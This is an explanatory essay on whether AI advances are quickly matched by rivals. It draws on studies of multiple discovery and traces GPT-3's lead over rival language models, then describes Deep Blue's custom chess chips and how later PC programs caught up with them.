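# AI advances that rivals were slow to match after they were announced

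## The claim that ideas are in the air

When a laboratory announces an advance in artificial intelligence (AI), its rivals often match it within months. A smaller number went unmatched for a year or more, although the whole field had heard of them. The main cases are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; AlphaGo, the Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind; AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes; GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023; and the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google.

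These cases bear on the claim that ideas are "in the air", meaning that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people will see the next step at about the same time, and it matters little who gets there first. The opposing view is that an advance depends on the particular people who made it, and might have waited decades without them. If ideas are in the air, leads in AI should be short, and a laboratory should gain little by keeping its methods secret. The claim is much older than AI, and most of the evidence for it comes from the history of science and invention.

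### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery means two or more people or groups reaching the same idea independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each devised a telephone, and Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Gray on 14 February 1876, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025).

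In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list, drawn from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, includes five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that inventions combine things that already exist, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). Critics later attacked the list for being imprecise about what makes two discoveries the same (INSEAD Knowledge, *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*). The complaint has some force, since whether Jouffroy's steamboat of 1783 and Fulton's of 1807 are one invention or two depends on how finely one describes them.

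The American sociologist Robert Merton made the boldest case in a 1961 paper. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so a discovery with a single discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. His explanation was that once a result is published, other people who were close to it drop the work, leaving only one name on record. When discoverers did not publish, others did tend to make the same discoveries. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished, and later scientists made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' anxiety about priority among Merton's more plausible arguments, since the anxiety would make little sense if nobody else were near the same result. However, hardly any fact could count against Merton's claim, because one can always suppose that an unknown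 rival gave up.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had yet properly identified. Historians know who succeeded but seldom how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot tell how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely in a given time. He also thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries, a view that allows for a long delay.

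### How often it happens

A list of coincidences shows that multiple discovery is possible, but measuring how common it is also requires counting the ideas that had only one discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of attempts to measure the rate. The rates it reports are low.

The oldest figure comes from Warren Hagstrom's spring 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in academia. About 63% said they had been "anticipated", or scooped, at least once in their careers. More relevant here, 1.2% said someone had already scooped their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, and the risk is the same in both halves, the chance of being scooped on any given project is about double that, or roughly 2.5%.

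Structural biology allows a more direct count. Researchers in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps a deposit hidden until publication, usually for two to six months, so two teams can complete the same structure without knowing of each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017 for such overlaps and found 1,611 races. About 5% of projects were in a race, and a team's chance of losing one was about 3%. Clancy, using an earlier version of the work, gives 2.9% as the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer. Scientists in the field think the risk is much higher. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission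 and publication at 27% on average. However, the count covers only races in which both teams finished, so it misses any group that saw a rival's paper halfway through its own experiments and gave up.

Patents give the lowest estimate of how often people independently invent the same thing. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, even if somebody else had filed sooner. When two applicants claimed substantially the same thing, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy takes all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, generously treats each as a true case of independent invention, and divides by some 6.3 million successful applications to get a rate of about 0.02%. This probably understates how often inventors had the same idea, because it doesn't count those who searched the records, found the idea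 taken and never filed.

### From a yearly rate to a twenty-year wait

These figures describe near-simultaneous discovery, and Clancy uses them to estimate the chance that an idea would turn up later if its discoverer had dropped it. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea in that year is *p*, so the chance that nobody does is 1 − *p*. If the same chance applies every year, the probability that the idea is still missing after twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 54% when *p* is 3% and 67% when *p* is 2%. On these assumptions, an abandoned idea is more likely than not to stay unfound for two decades. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers both of them, the figures rise to 74–82%.

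The table applies the formula to several yearly rates and adds the time after which the odds of discovery become even.

| Chance per year that someone finds the idea | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | practically nil | 1 |

It is a simplification to assume that a missed idea has the same chance of being found each year. The idea may become easier to see as neighbouring knowledge fills in, or the field may move on without it. Periods when politics cut scientists off from one another allow a rough check on how long ideas stay missed. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two camps, judged by the titles of their papers, drifted further apart each year. Clancy also repeats a story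 from the end of the Cold War, when the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a good deal of work on problems like one that had stumped him for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might help. So even able people can miss a discoverable idea for a long time. How often this happened with major results is unclear, since the papers of American mathematicians did not change much in number or in citations when the Soviet work arrived.

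The main objection is that some ideas attract more researchers than others. Proteins that looked important beforehand drew many more teams. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper (Hill and Stein, 2025), adds that researchers finished the more promising structures faster, and less well. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year instead of 2–3%, the probability that nobody finds it in twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration, not a measurement, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. He concludes that central ideas have plenty of redundancy, because many people could find them, while peripheral ideas have little. The discoveries that could easily be missed are those whose importance nobody sees until afterwards.

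Potter's count fits this. He looked for independent efforts at about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found them for 105 (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. These rates are far above any in Clancy's review. Some of the gap may come from documentation, because historians track down the forgotten rivals of famous inventors like Edison but not those of people who invented minor things. Potter also had to judge case by case whether two inventors had worked independently.

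Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citation data to test the claim for science. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same reference as versions of one breakthrough. If discoverers arrived at random and at the same average rate for every problem, most breakthroughs would have a similar, small number of versions, but a few had very many. Li and colleagues read this as support for Merton. It is stronger evidence that attention concentrates on certain problems, because two papers can displace the same older paper without sharing an idea. Their example of independent discovery is the double helix of DNA, which they credit to Franklin and Gosling as well as to Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen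 X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory.

Somebody else, then, would probably have found the biggest ideas within a couple of decades, but AI companies compete over shorter periods. At a rate of 10% a year, an idea has an even chance of being rediscovered only after about seven years. For a rival to have an even chance of finding it within one year, the rate would have to be 50%, well above the rate in any of these studies. But the studies all concern people who did not know that the thing had been done, whereas rivals do know after an announcement.

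### Same idea or same capability

"Ideas are in the air" covers two predictions. The first is that rivals will soon have the same idea without learning it from the discoverer. The second is that rivals will soon have a system that performs as well, however they get it.

A rival can have the same idea independently without being able to make it work, or can learn to make it work by copying someone else. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day. Bell Labs had one two decades later. Wilhelm Ostwald took the right approach to making ammonia, using high pressure and metal catalysts, but failed where Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. In 33 of the 105 cases where Potter found more than one effort, the others got no further than a plausible description or an unsuccessful attempt. Thomas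 Hancock, by contrast, was soon able to vulcanise rubber, but only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's product and worked out what had been done to it.

A long lead in AI is direct evidence against only the second prediction, because rivals may have had the idea all along but lacked the machines, staff or desire to use it. Likewise, a quick match is weak evidence for the first prediction if the rivals had read the paper.

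Besides the right idea, an AI developer needs enough computing power to train a system. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples or practice tasks and changes the numbers slightly to improve the results. The final numbers are the weights, and anyone who has them and the software to run them has the trained system. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic training takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions or multiplications. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy one chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for more than 300 years. Ten thousand such chips, working at full speed, would finish it in 12 days. A rival with the right idea but only a few dozen chips is in roughly the same position as Lilienfeld,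 without the means to build what the idea describes.

How much a rival must do alone also depends on how much the developer disclosed. A company may publish only the result, such as a score or a victory in a match. It may also describe the method, release the code, or let anyone download the weights (known as open weights). With open weights, others can have the capability the same day without having the idea or the training compute, so their success is no evidence that the idea was in the air. A rival that has seen only the result knows it is possible but still has to find out how to achieve it. If the rival succeeds quickly, it has come close to an independent discovery.

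## What it means for an advance to go unmatched

A lead is the time between the first public demonstration of a result and the first time a rival system matches it on a stated test. A rival system matches a result when it reaches the same level of performance, by whatever method. A rival can therefore match the leader by training its model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), although this is poor evidence that the rival could have had the idea. Downloading the leader's weights and running them does not count as a match, because the system is still the leader's.

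Replication is narrower than matching, because it means rebuilding the same method and getting the same performance. Researchers usually get more credit for improving on a result than for repeating it, so rivals can match an advance several times without anyone replicating it. An attempt is a serious effort to match a result, with staff and computing power behind it. If nobody tries, a long lead is not evidence that the result was hard to match.

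Even with these definitions, one advance can have several leads of very different lengths. An example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could do many tasks after a user typed a few worked examples into its prompt. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how organisations other than OpenAI came to have similar models.

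### When GPT-3's lead ended

DeepMind was the first to have a better model than GPT-3. Its Gopher, with 280 billion weights, dates from December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind kept it private for another year, so hardly anyone outside the company could have known about it. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described Gopher in December 2021, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

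The seven months run from the day OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to the day DeepMind finished Gopher. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities gives an estimate that the paper could have come out four months earlier. If so, OpenAI had its model by January 2020, and the gap between the two finished systems was at least 11 months. The seven months still show how soon a well-equipped rival matched GPT-3 after it was announced. But DeepMind had already begun work by then. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that the company started enlarging its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work a push inside the organisation.

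One could also count from the date the method became public. For GPT-3 that was mostly the day of the announcement, since the paper gave the model's design and training settings, though not the code or the weights. But OpenAI researchers had published the main idea in January 2020, with evidence that language models improve predictably as developers add weights, data and computing power. GPT-3 applied that idea on a large scale. Counting from January adds four months to every figure.

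Other companies showed comparable models before DeepMind did. In August 2021 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which had 178 billion weights and which Cottier judged to be about as good as GPT-3. Unlike these companies, Meta was trying to rebuild GPT-3 itself. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented the result in May 2022. Meta gave its largest model, OPT-175B, the same number of weights as GPT-3 and largely followed GPT-3's published settings, but assembled its own training text. Cottier counted OPT-175B as the first successful replication, 23 months after the original.

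Cottier also treated OPT-175B as the first model with open weights that was as good as GPT-3. That is generous, because Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion weights but required researchers to apply for the full one. The first model of similar strength that anyone could download was BLOOM, which came two months later from a collaboration that Hugging Face had started. Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022 still no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

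| What ends the lead | System | Date | Months after May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival finishes a better model | Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| A rival announces a model of similar strength | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 15 |
| DeepMind makes its better model public | Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
| A rival completes a deliberate replication and shares the weights on request | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
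| Anyone can download a model of similar strength | BLOOM | July 2022 | 26 |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | None by mid-November 2022 | – | more than 29 |

Meta spent only a small part of the 23 months on copying GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days from starting the project to having a trained model, OPT-175B, even though OpenAI had not released its training code. Meta had the model in January 2022 and published four months later. Waiting also saved money. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due largely to Meta's newer chips. The 23 months are therefore a poor guide to how long the work takes once a large company decides to do it.

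### Which test, and which version

Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3 depends on the test. Cottier required a replica to have the same design as the original and to score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 benchmarks, so it only just passed. Cottier called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta's researchers had described the two models as "comparable", so the test relies partly on the claim it is meant to check.

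The average also hides large differences between tasks, so one could report that Meta had fallen short of GPT-3, equalled it or beaten it, depending on the task chosen. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Zhang and colleagues found OPT roughly level with GPT-3 on 10 tasks and behind on three, while on three more both models' results were erratic. They left two tasks out of the average because each seemed to favour one of the models. On one of these, a reading test named MultiRC, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service. OPT-175B was clearly better at detecting hate speech. Given one example, it scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.62 for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspected that safety controls in OpenAI's service had held GPT-3 back, and that OPT had benefited from the unmoderated social media discussions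 in its training text.

Gopher's superiority is less open to dispute, but it also depends on how many tasks a rival has to win. Rae and colleagues found that Gopher beat the best earlier language model result on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison, with smaller gains in logical and mathematical reasoning. If a rival had to win every task, even Gopher would not qualify, but nearly any model would if one win were enough.

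Comparisons across companies were also unreliable because developers tested their models on different tasks and in different ways. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. Until then, the average model had results for only 17.9% of their core tasks, and some prominent models had no tasks in common. They also report that details of the prompt can move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%, so a 2% threshold means little unless both models are tested under identical conditions. The language of the test also matters. The South Korean company Naver announced a model with 204 billion weights in May 2021, which might shorten GPT-3's lead to 12 months, but Naver had built it for Korean and most of the usual benchmarks are in English.

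Cottier came to doubt the 23-month figure. Readers of his study objected that people who worked with OPT found it much worse than GPT-3, whatever the benchmarks showed. He replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He knew of no other success when he finished the study in December 2022, so without OPT-175B the time to replicate GPT-3 was at least 30 months. GPT-3 may never be replicated, because by then a developer with the money to train such a model had every reason to build a better one. Replication is therefore a misleading measure of a lead, since an advance may never be copied even after everyone has overtaken it.

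Some of those complaints may have been about a later version of GPT-3, since OpenAI kept improving the model and its customers in 2022 were no longer using the May 2020 version. In tests that Liang and colleagues published in November 2022, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions had the highest accuracy of the 30 models. The open models, including OPT-175B, trailed the best closed ones on all the core tasks. If a rival must equal the latest version, GPT-3 was still unmatched in that comparison after 30 months. However, Liang and colleagues had not been able to include Gopher or PaLM, a large Google model, and expected both to do well.

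A fair way to test whether rivals can reproduce an advance is to compare their systems with the version the company first announced, under the conditions in which it first showed the result. Comparing them with the latest version is a poorer test, because a company that improves its system every few months could keep its lead forever, even if its rivals reproduced each version half a year later. Comparison with the latest version is reasonable for a customer who wants to know which company is ahead.

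### Why no rival appears

Even when the test and the dates are settled, an advance that goes years without a known match looks like a lasting lead to outsiders, whatever the reason. Rivals may have tried and failed, or they may not have tried. The developer may have retired the original, so nobody can compare anything with it. Or a rival may have matched it privately and said nothing.

Failed attempts are the best evidence that an advance is hard to match, and they can show where the difficulty lies. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, began as an effort to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights and performed clearly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that the team had lacked computing power more than skill. Groups seldom publish their failures, so Merton's complaint about unrecorded failures in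 science applies to AI as well.

Google is the clearest example of a company that could have built a model like GPT-3 but for a long time did not. According to Cottier at Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power before GPT-3 came out, but had not grasped how useful such a model would be or how reliably language models improve with size. Google did not publish PaLM, which was much stronger than GPT-3, until April 2022. Cottier attributed the delay more to a lack of interest than to a lack of ability.

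He also made an educated guess that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, another group would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18. This is somewhat at odds with his view that the best-equipped laboratories had missed the point. If the guess is roughly right, though, other groups were already close to the discovery, and the 23 months it took to replicate GPT-3 is not evidence against that.

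When a system is no longer available, rivals can be compared with it only indirectly. IBM retired Deep Blue after its victory in 1997, so no later chess program could play it, and anyone estimating when another program first equaled it must use other evidence, such as results against strong human players. Language models have a milder version of this problem. Once a company changes or withdraws the model behind its online service, rivals can compare their own models only with the scores it published, which they may be unable to reproduce, as Meta's researchers found with MultiRC.

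DeepMind had Gopher, which matched a rival's announced model, for a year before publishing it. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months sooner, and that it held back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Gopher's development date is public only because DeepMind eventually published the model and gave the date. Other companies may have had equally good systems that they never mentioned. The time between public announcements is therefore an upper limit on the actual lead, since rivals may have caught up well before they announced it.

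Of these situations, only failed attempts count directly against the view that rivals will soon reproduce any advance. A private match supports that view, and the other two don't test it. Any figure for the length of a lead must therefore be given with the test for a match, the start date and the names of those who tried. If nobody is known to have tried, even a ten-year lead may only mean that rivals weren't interested.

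## Deep Blue and the advantage of custom chips

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. More than nine years passed before another computer beat a reigning champion in a match at normal tournament speed. The obvious explanation is hardware. IBM had built 480 chips that only played chess, while most of its rivals wrote programs for ordinary personal computers (PCs). Whether hardware explains the gap depends on what the chips did.

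### How a chess program searches

Chess programs of the time followed a design that the American mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program looks ahead through the possible sequences of moves to some limit and scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how far ahead the computer is, usually in pawns. It then works backwards to choose its first move, assuming that it will always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

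Alpha-beta search gives the same answer with much less work, because a single strong reply is enough to rule out a bad move. Suppose the computer can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The table gives the value of the position after each reply, in the order the program examines them.

| Computer's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
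| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | skipped | skipped | −2 at most |
| C | +2 | 0 | skipped | 0 at most |

A is worth +1, because the opponent would choose the reply that leaves the computer only one pawn ahead. The first reply to B leaves the computer two pawns behind, so B cannot be better than A, whatever the other two replies lead to. C could still beat A after the first reply, but the second brings it down to 0. The program plays A after evaluating six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the value the computer is already sure of, here +1, and beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent, which is used in deeper trees.

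The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position has *b* moves, looking *d* plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means evaluating *b*ᵈ positions. Alpha-beta needs only about 2*b*ᵈᐟ² if it always examines the best move first. That lets a program search roughly twice as deep in the same time, according to Hsu (1999), the engineer who designed Deep Blue's chips. The worst order saves nothing. In the example, a program that examined B, then C, then A, and began each time with the opponent's weakest reply, would evaluate all nine positions. A fast chess machine therefore needs a quick way to find the promising moves.

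A chess program also needs to avoid stopping its search in the middle of an exchange, such as after its queen has taken a pawn but before the opponent takes the queen. Programs therefore follow captures beyond the normal limit until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this quiescence search was worth four extra plies. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four full plies can multiply the number by a thousand.

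### What IBM put into silicon

Hsu started building chess machines in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and his colleague Murray Campbell joined IBM in 1989, IEEE Spectrum reports. IBM had approached them, Campbell told Scientific American. The first Deep Blue chip then took three years to design, and Hsu revised it for the 1997 match.

Each chip contained an electronic chessboard, an 8 × 8 grid of cells that each stored the piece on one square and all worked at once. To find a capture, the chip sent signals along the lines of attack of every piece belonging to the side to move, and selected the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached. It then sent signals outwards from that piece's square and selected the least valuable piece that could take it. The chip therefore generated a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn, which is close to the order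 that alpha-beta needs.

Other circuits evaluated the position. A fast part took one clock cycle to add up the largest items, such as the value of each piece on its square. A slow part took 11 cycles and scored finer points, including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. The chip skipped the slow part when the fast estimate was sufficient, and at realistic depths only about 15% of positions needed the slow part. Hsu calculated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process a position that took the chip about 10 cycles. One chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

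The chips sat in an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips. In a typical 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 divided the next four, and the chips handled the last four. The processors' software dealt with less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the depth. Along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, the software extended the search to about 40 plies. The machine averaged 200 million positions a second.

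The 1996 version of Deep Blue searched about 100 million positions a second, but that speed was not enough to beat Kasparov. The match was level after four games, then he worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. For the 1997 rematch, Hsu prioritized chess knowledge over speed. The team could adjust the weight of each evaluation feature in software, and did so between games.

IBM hid little of the method. Two years before the win, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane described a machine that combined custom circuits, parallel search and new search algorithms in *Deep Blue System Overview*. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, says, though, that before the match outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chip for the final version and had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on the machine's chess knowledge. Hsu's 1999 article then explained the chip circuit by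 circuit, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) gave the reasons for the main design decisions. They attributed the win to several factors, including the chip, the parallel computer, the search extensions and the complex evaluation function. Rivals could read all this, but they still had no chips and no sponsor willing to pay for years of chip design.

### Dating the catch-up

Since IBM retired Deep Blue within months of the rematch, according to AI Business, the table relies on results against people.

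| Date | Machine and opponent | Hardware | Positions per second | Score, machine first | Years after Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 30 processors, 480 chess chips | 200 million | 3.5–2.5 | – |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik | 8 PC processors | 3 million | 4–4 | 5.4 |
| February 2003 | Deep Junior v Kasparov | 8 processors | 3 million | 3–3 | 5.7 |
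| June 2005 | Hydra v Michael Adams | 32 processors with chess hardware | 200 million | 5.5–0.5 | 8.1 |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | Server | 9.5 million | 4–2 | 9.6 |
| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 v tournament field | Mobile phone | – | 9.5–0.5 | 12.2 |

Deep Blue's lead lasted less than five and a half years, if drawing a match with the world champion counts as matching it. Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov in 2000, drew with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. Deep Fritz was a version of a commercial PC program, running on eight Pentium III processors at 900 MHz, according to its publisher, ChessBase. Kohlmeyer (2022) recalls in *20 years ago* that Kramnik led 3–1 at half-time, then tired in the heat and lost two games in a row. That makes the program look lucky, but Kramnik had insisted on receiving a copy several months in advance, as the grandmaster John Nunn noted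 in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005). Kasparov had no such chance to study Deep Blue.

Kasparov, still the highest-rated player, drew matches with two programs in 2003. The first was Deep Junior, which Rediff (2003) described as evaluating positions better than Deep Blue had. The second was X3D Fritz, and *The Year 2003 in Review* records that he and the program won one game each. After that match, Kasparov said that programs were now stronger than Deep Blue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Match Ends in Tie*. His opinion carries weight because he had played Deep Blue and the newer programs, but he had also accused IBM's team of cheating in 1997 and had little reason to praise their machine.

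Nobody can say exactly how strong Deep Blue was. Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point advantage means an expected score of about 64%. Kasparov's rating was about 2815, and Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against him corresponds to a rating of about 2875. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would give less than 2760. Hsu warned against taking the figure too seriously.

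On the stricter test of beating the reigning champion, the lead lasted until Deep Fritz defeated Kramnik 4–2 in Bonn (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). In the second game Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move in an otherwise drawn position. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, he would still have lost 3.5–2.5, the score by which Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Kramnik again had the program many months beforehand. Friedel (2022) describes in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* how Kramnik could also see its prepared opening moves on the screen during play.

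By 2009 a phone could beat grandmasters at tournament speed. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives the program a performance rating of 2938, which is higher than any rating Kasparov ever had. The program ran on an HTC handset with a 528 MHz processor, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. The rating is less informative than it looks, because the field contained nobody near championship level and ratings from a nearly perfect score are very sensitive to small changes in the result. Half a point less would have cut this one by more than 100 points.

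The most reasonable estimate of Deep Blue's lead is therefore five to six years, and even that may be too long. No reigning champion played a match against a computer between 1997 and the Bahrain match, which the organisers postponed twice after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A program could have reached Deep Blue's level in that time without a match to prove it.

### Software in place of speed

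PCs were still far slower than Deep Blue. The programs that drew in 2002 and 2003 searched about 1/67 as many positions a second, and the Bonn machine searched about 1/21 as many. The programming blog Coding Horror measured a home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo chip at 4.45 million positions a second, which put it between the machines that Hsu's team had in 1989 (2 million) and 1991 (7 million).

Better software made up the difference, mainly by wasting less of the search on poor moves. Friedel's article reports that Fritz's screen in Bonn showed a search of 18 plies in 28 seconds, with some lines going much deeper. At the speed shown, that took about 265 million positions. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move and reached about 12 plies outside the forcing lines. The comparison overstates Fritz's advantage, because a program that discards many moves early can report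 a greater depth without checking every move along the way, and this position had relatively few pieces left. Even so, Fritz searched about 150 times fewer positions.

Hydra, sponsored by the Pal Group of Abu Dhabi, also had special hardware. It used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. ChessBase reported that it searched 200 million positions a second, the same as Deep Blue. In June 2005 it easily beat Adams, then seventh in the world. The statistician Jeff Sonas, whose method gives less credit for short matches, rated that performance at 2850 and Deep Blue's against Kasparov at 2806. Yet special hardware no longer gave Hydra a clear advantage over PC programs. In Bilbao in 2004, Hydra had scored 3.5 out of 4 against strong grandmasters, but Nunn pointed out that Fritz had made the same score on a laptop from a local department store.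 Hydra's sponsors later ended the project, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

### Modern programs on old machines

*Measuring hardware overhang*, an experiment published in 2020, tested how little hardware the best chess software needs, using Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. The experiment used thousands of games between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and older programs of known strength. The slowed program reached a rating of 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions a second. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, which came out in 1994, could run at that speed. With the right program, an ordinary PC could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

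The main weakness of this experiment is memory. Stockfish had about 1 GB, while a contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalled that a typical 486 computer had 4 to 8 MB. Much of a chess program's memory only stores positions it has already searched, and *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that changing the size of this store affects Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo points. However, that estimate comes from modern machines and may not hold for one with 4 MB.

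Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes a more extreme test with the newer Stockfish 17.1. The experimenter, who writes as EvilNalu, ran it on a cheap single-board computer at 2,200 positions a second. It easily beat the version of Fritz that had drawn with Kramnik, even though Fritz was searching 3.5 million positions a second. He then slowed Stockfish 17.1 further, cut its thinking time, and played it against Stockfish 1.0, which he had found to be about 50 rating points stronger than that version of Fritz. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100 at the equivalent of 50 positions a second, and 59.5 at the equivalent of 100. He concluded that it becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second, two million times fewer than Deep Blue searched.

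The exact figure is uncertain. EvilNalu had to assume the old Fritz played at 2800 based on eight games against one tired human opponent, and a 100-game match between programs leaves an uncertainty of about 60 points either way. But doubling the speed added roughly 150 points, so even a 300-point error would only raise the requirement to several hundred positions a second.

A more serious objection is that the software itself depends on later hardware. Stockfish 17.1 evaluates positions with a neural network, which would not fit in the memory of a computer old enough to run it at 100 positions a second. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued more generally, in an online discussion in October 2025, that most of the progress in chess software came about because faster machines and larger memories allowed it. He was responding to a test that Zhukov (2025) had posted in *The future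 of computer chess*. In the test, Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time on the same kind of hardware. Zhukov also pointed to ice4, a 4,096-byte chess program rated 3151 on a list of computer programs. Its code would fit easily on a 1980s home computer, although its rating comes from a modern one.

Whittington's objection is stronger for writing such programs than for running them. Stockfish's developers ask volunteers to donate hours or days of computing time to help improve it. A programmer in 1994 could not have played nearly as many test games to learn which changes helped. So the 486 experiment is good evidence that desktop computers of the time were powerful enough, but not that anyone then could have developed the program.

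### Chips or better chess

Hsu reported a test that comes close to separating the effect of the chip's speed from that of better search or evaluation. In early 1997 a hardware fault and a reduced clock speed left a single chip running at 7% to 14% of its normal rate, about as fast as the best commercial program searched on a 180 MHz PC. It played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Since the speeds were about equal, the chip must have searched or evaluated better. Hsu put its advantage at 200 rating points or more with 95% confidence. He cautioned, though, that in later games his machines had won by repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses, so the results were weak evidence of strength against other opponents.

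But the better evaluation also depended on the chip. A 180 MHz PC that needed 40,000 instructions per position to imitate the chip would have managed about 4,500 positions a second, assuming one instruction per clock cycle. Even the faulty chip handled at least 140,000. A PC programmer who copied Deep Blue's evaluation function from a published description would have given the program more chess knowledge but lost most of its search speed.

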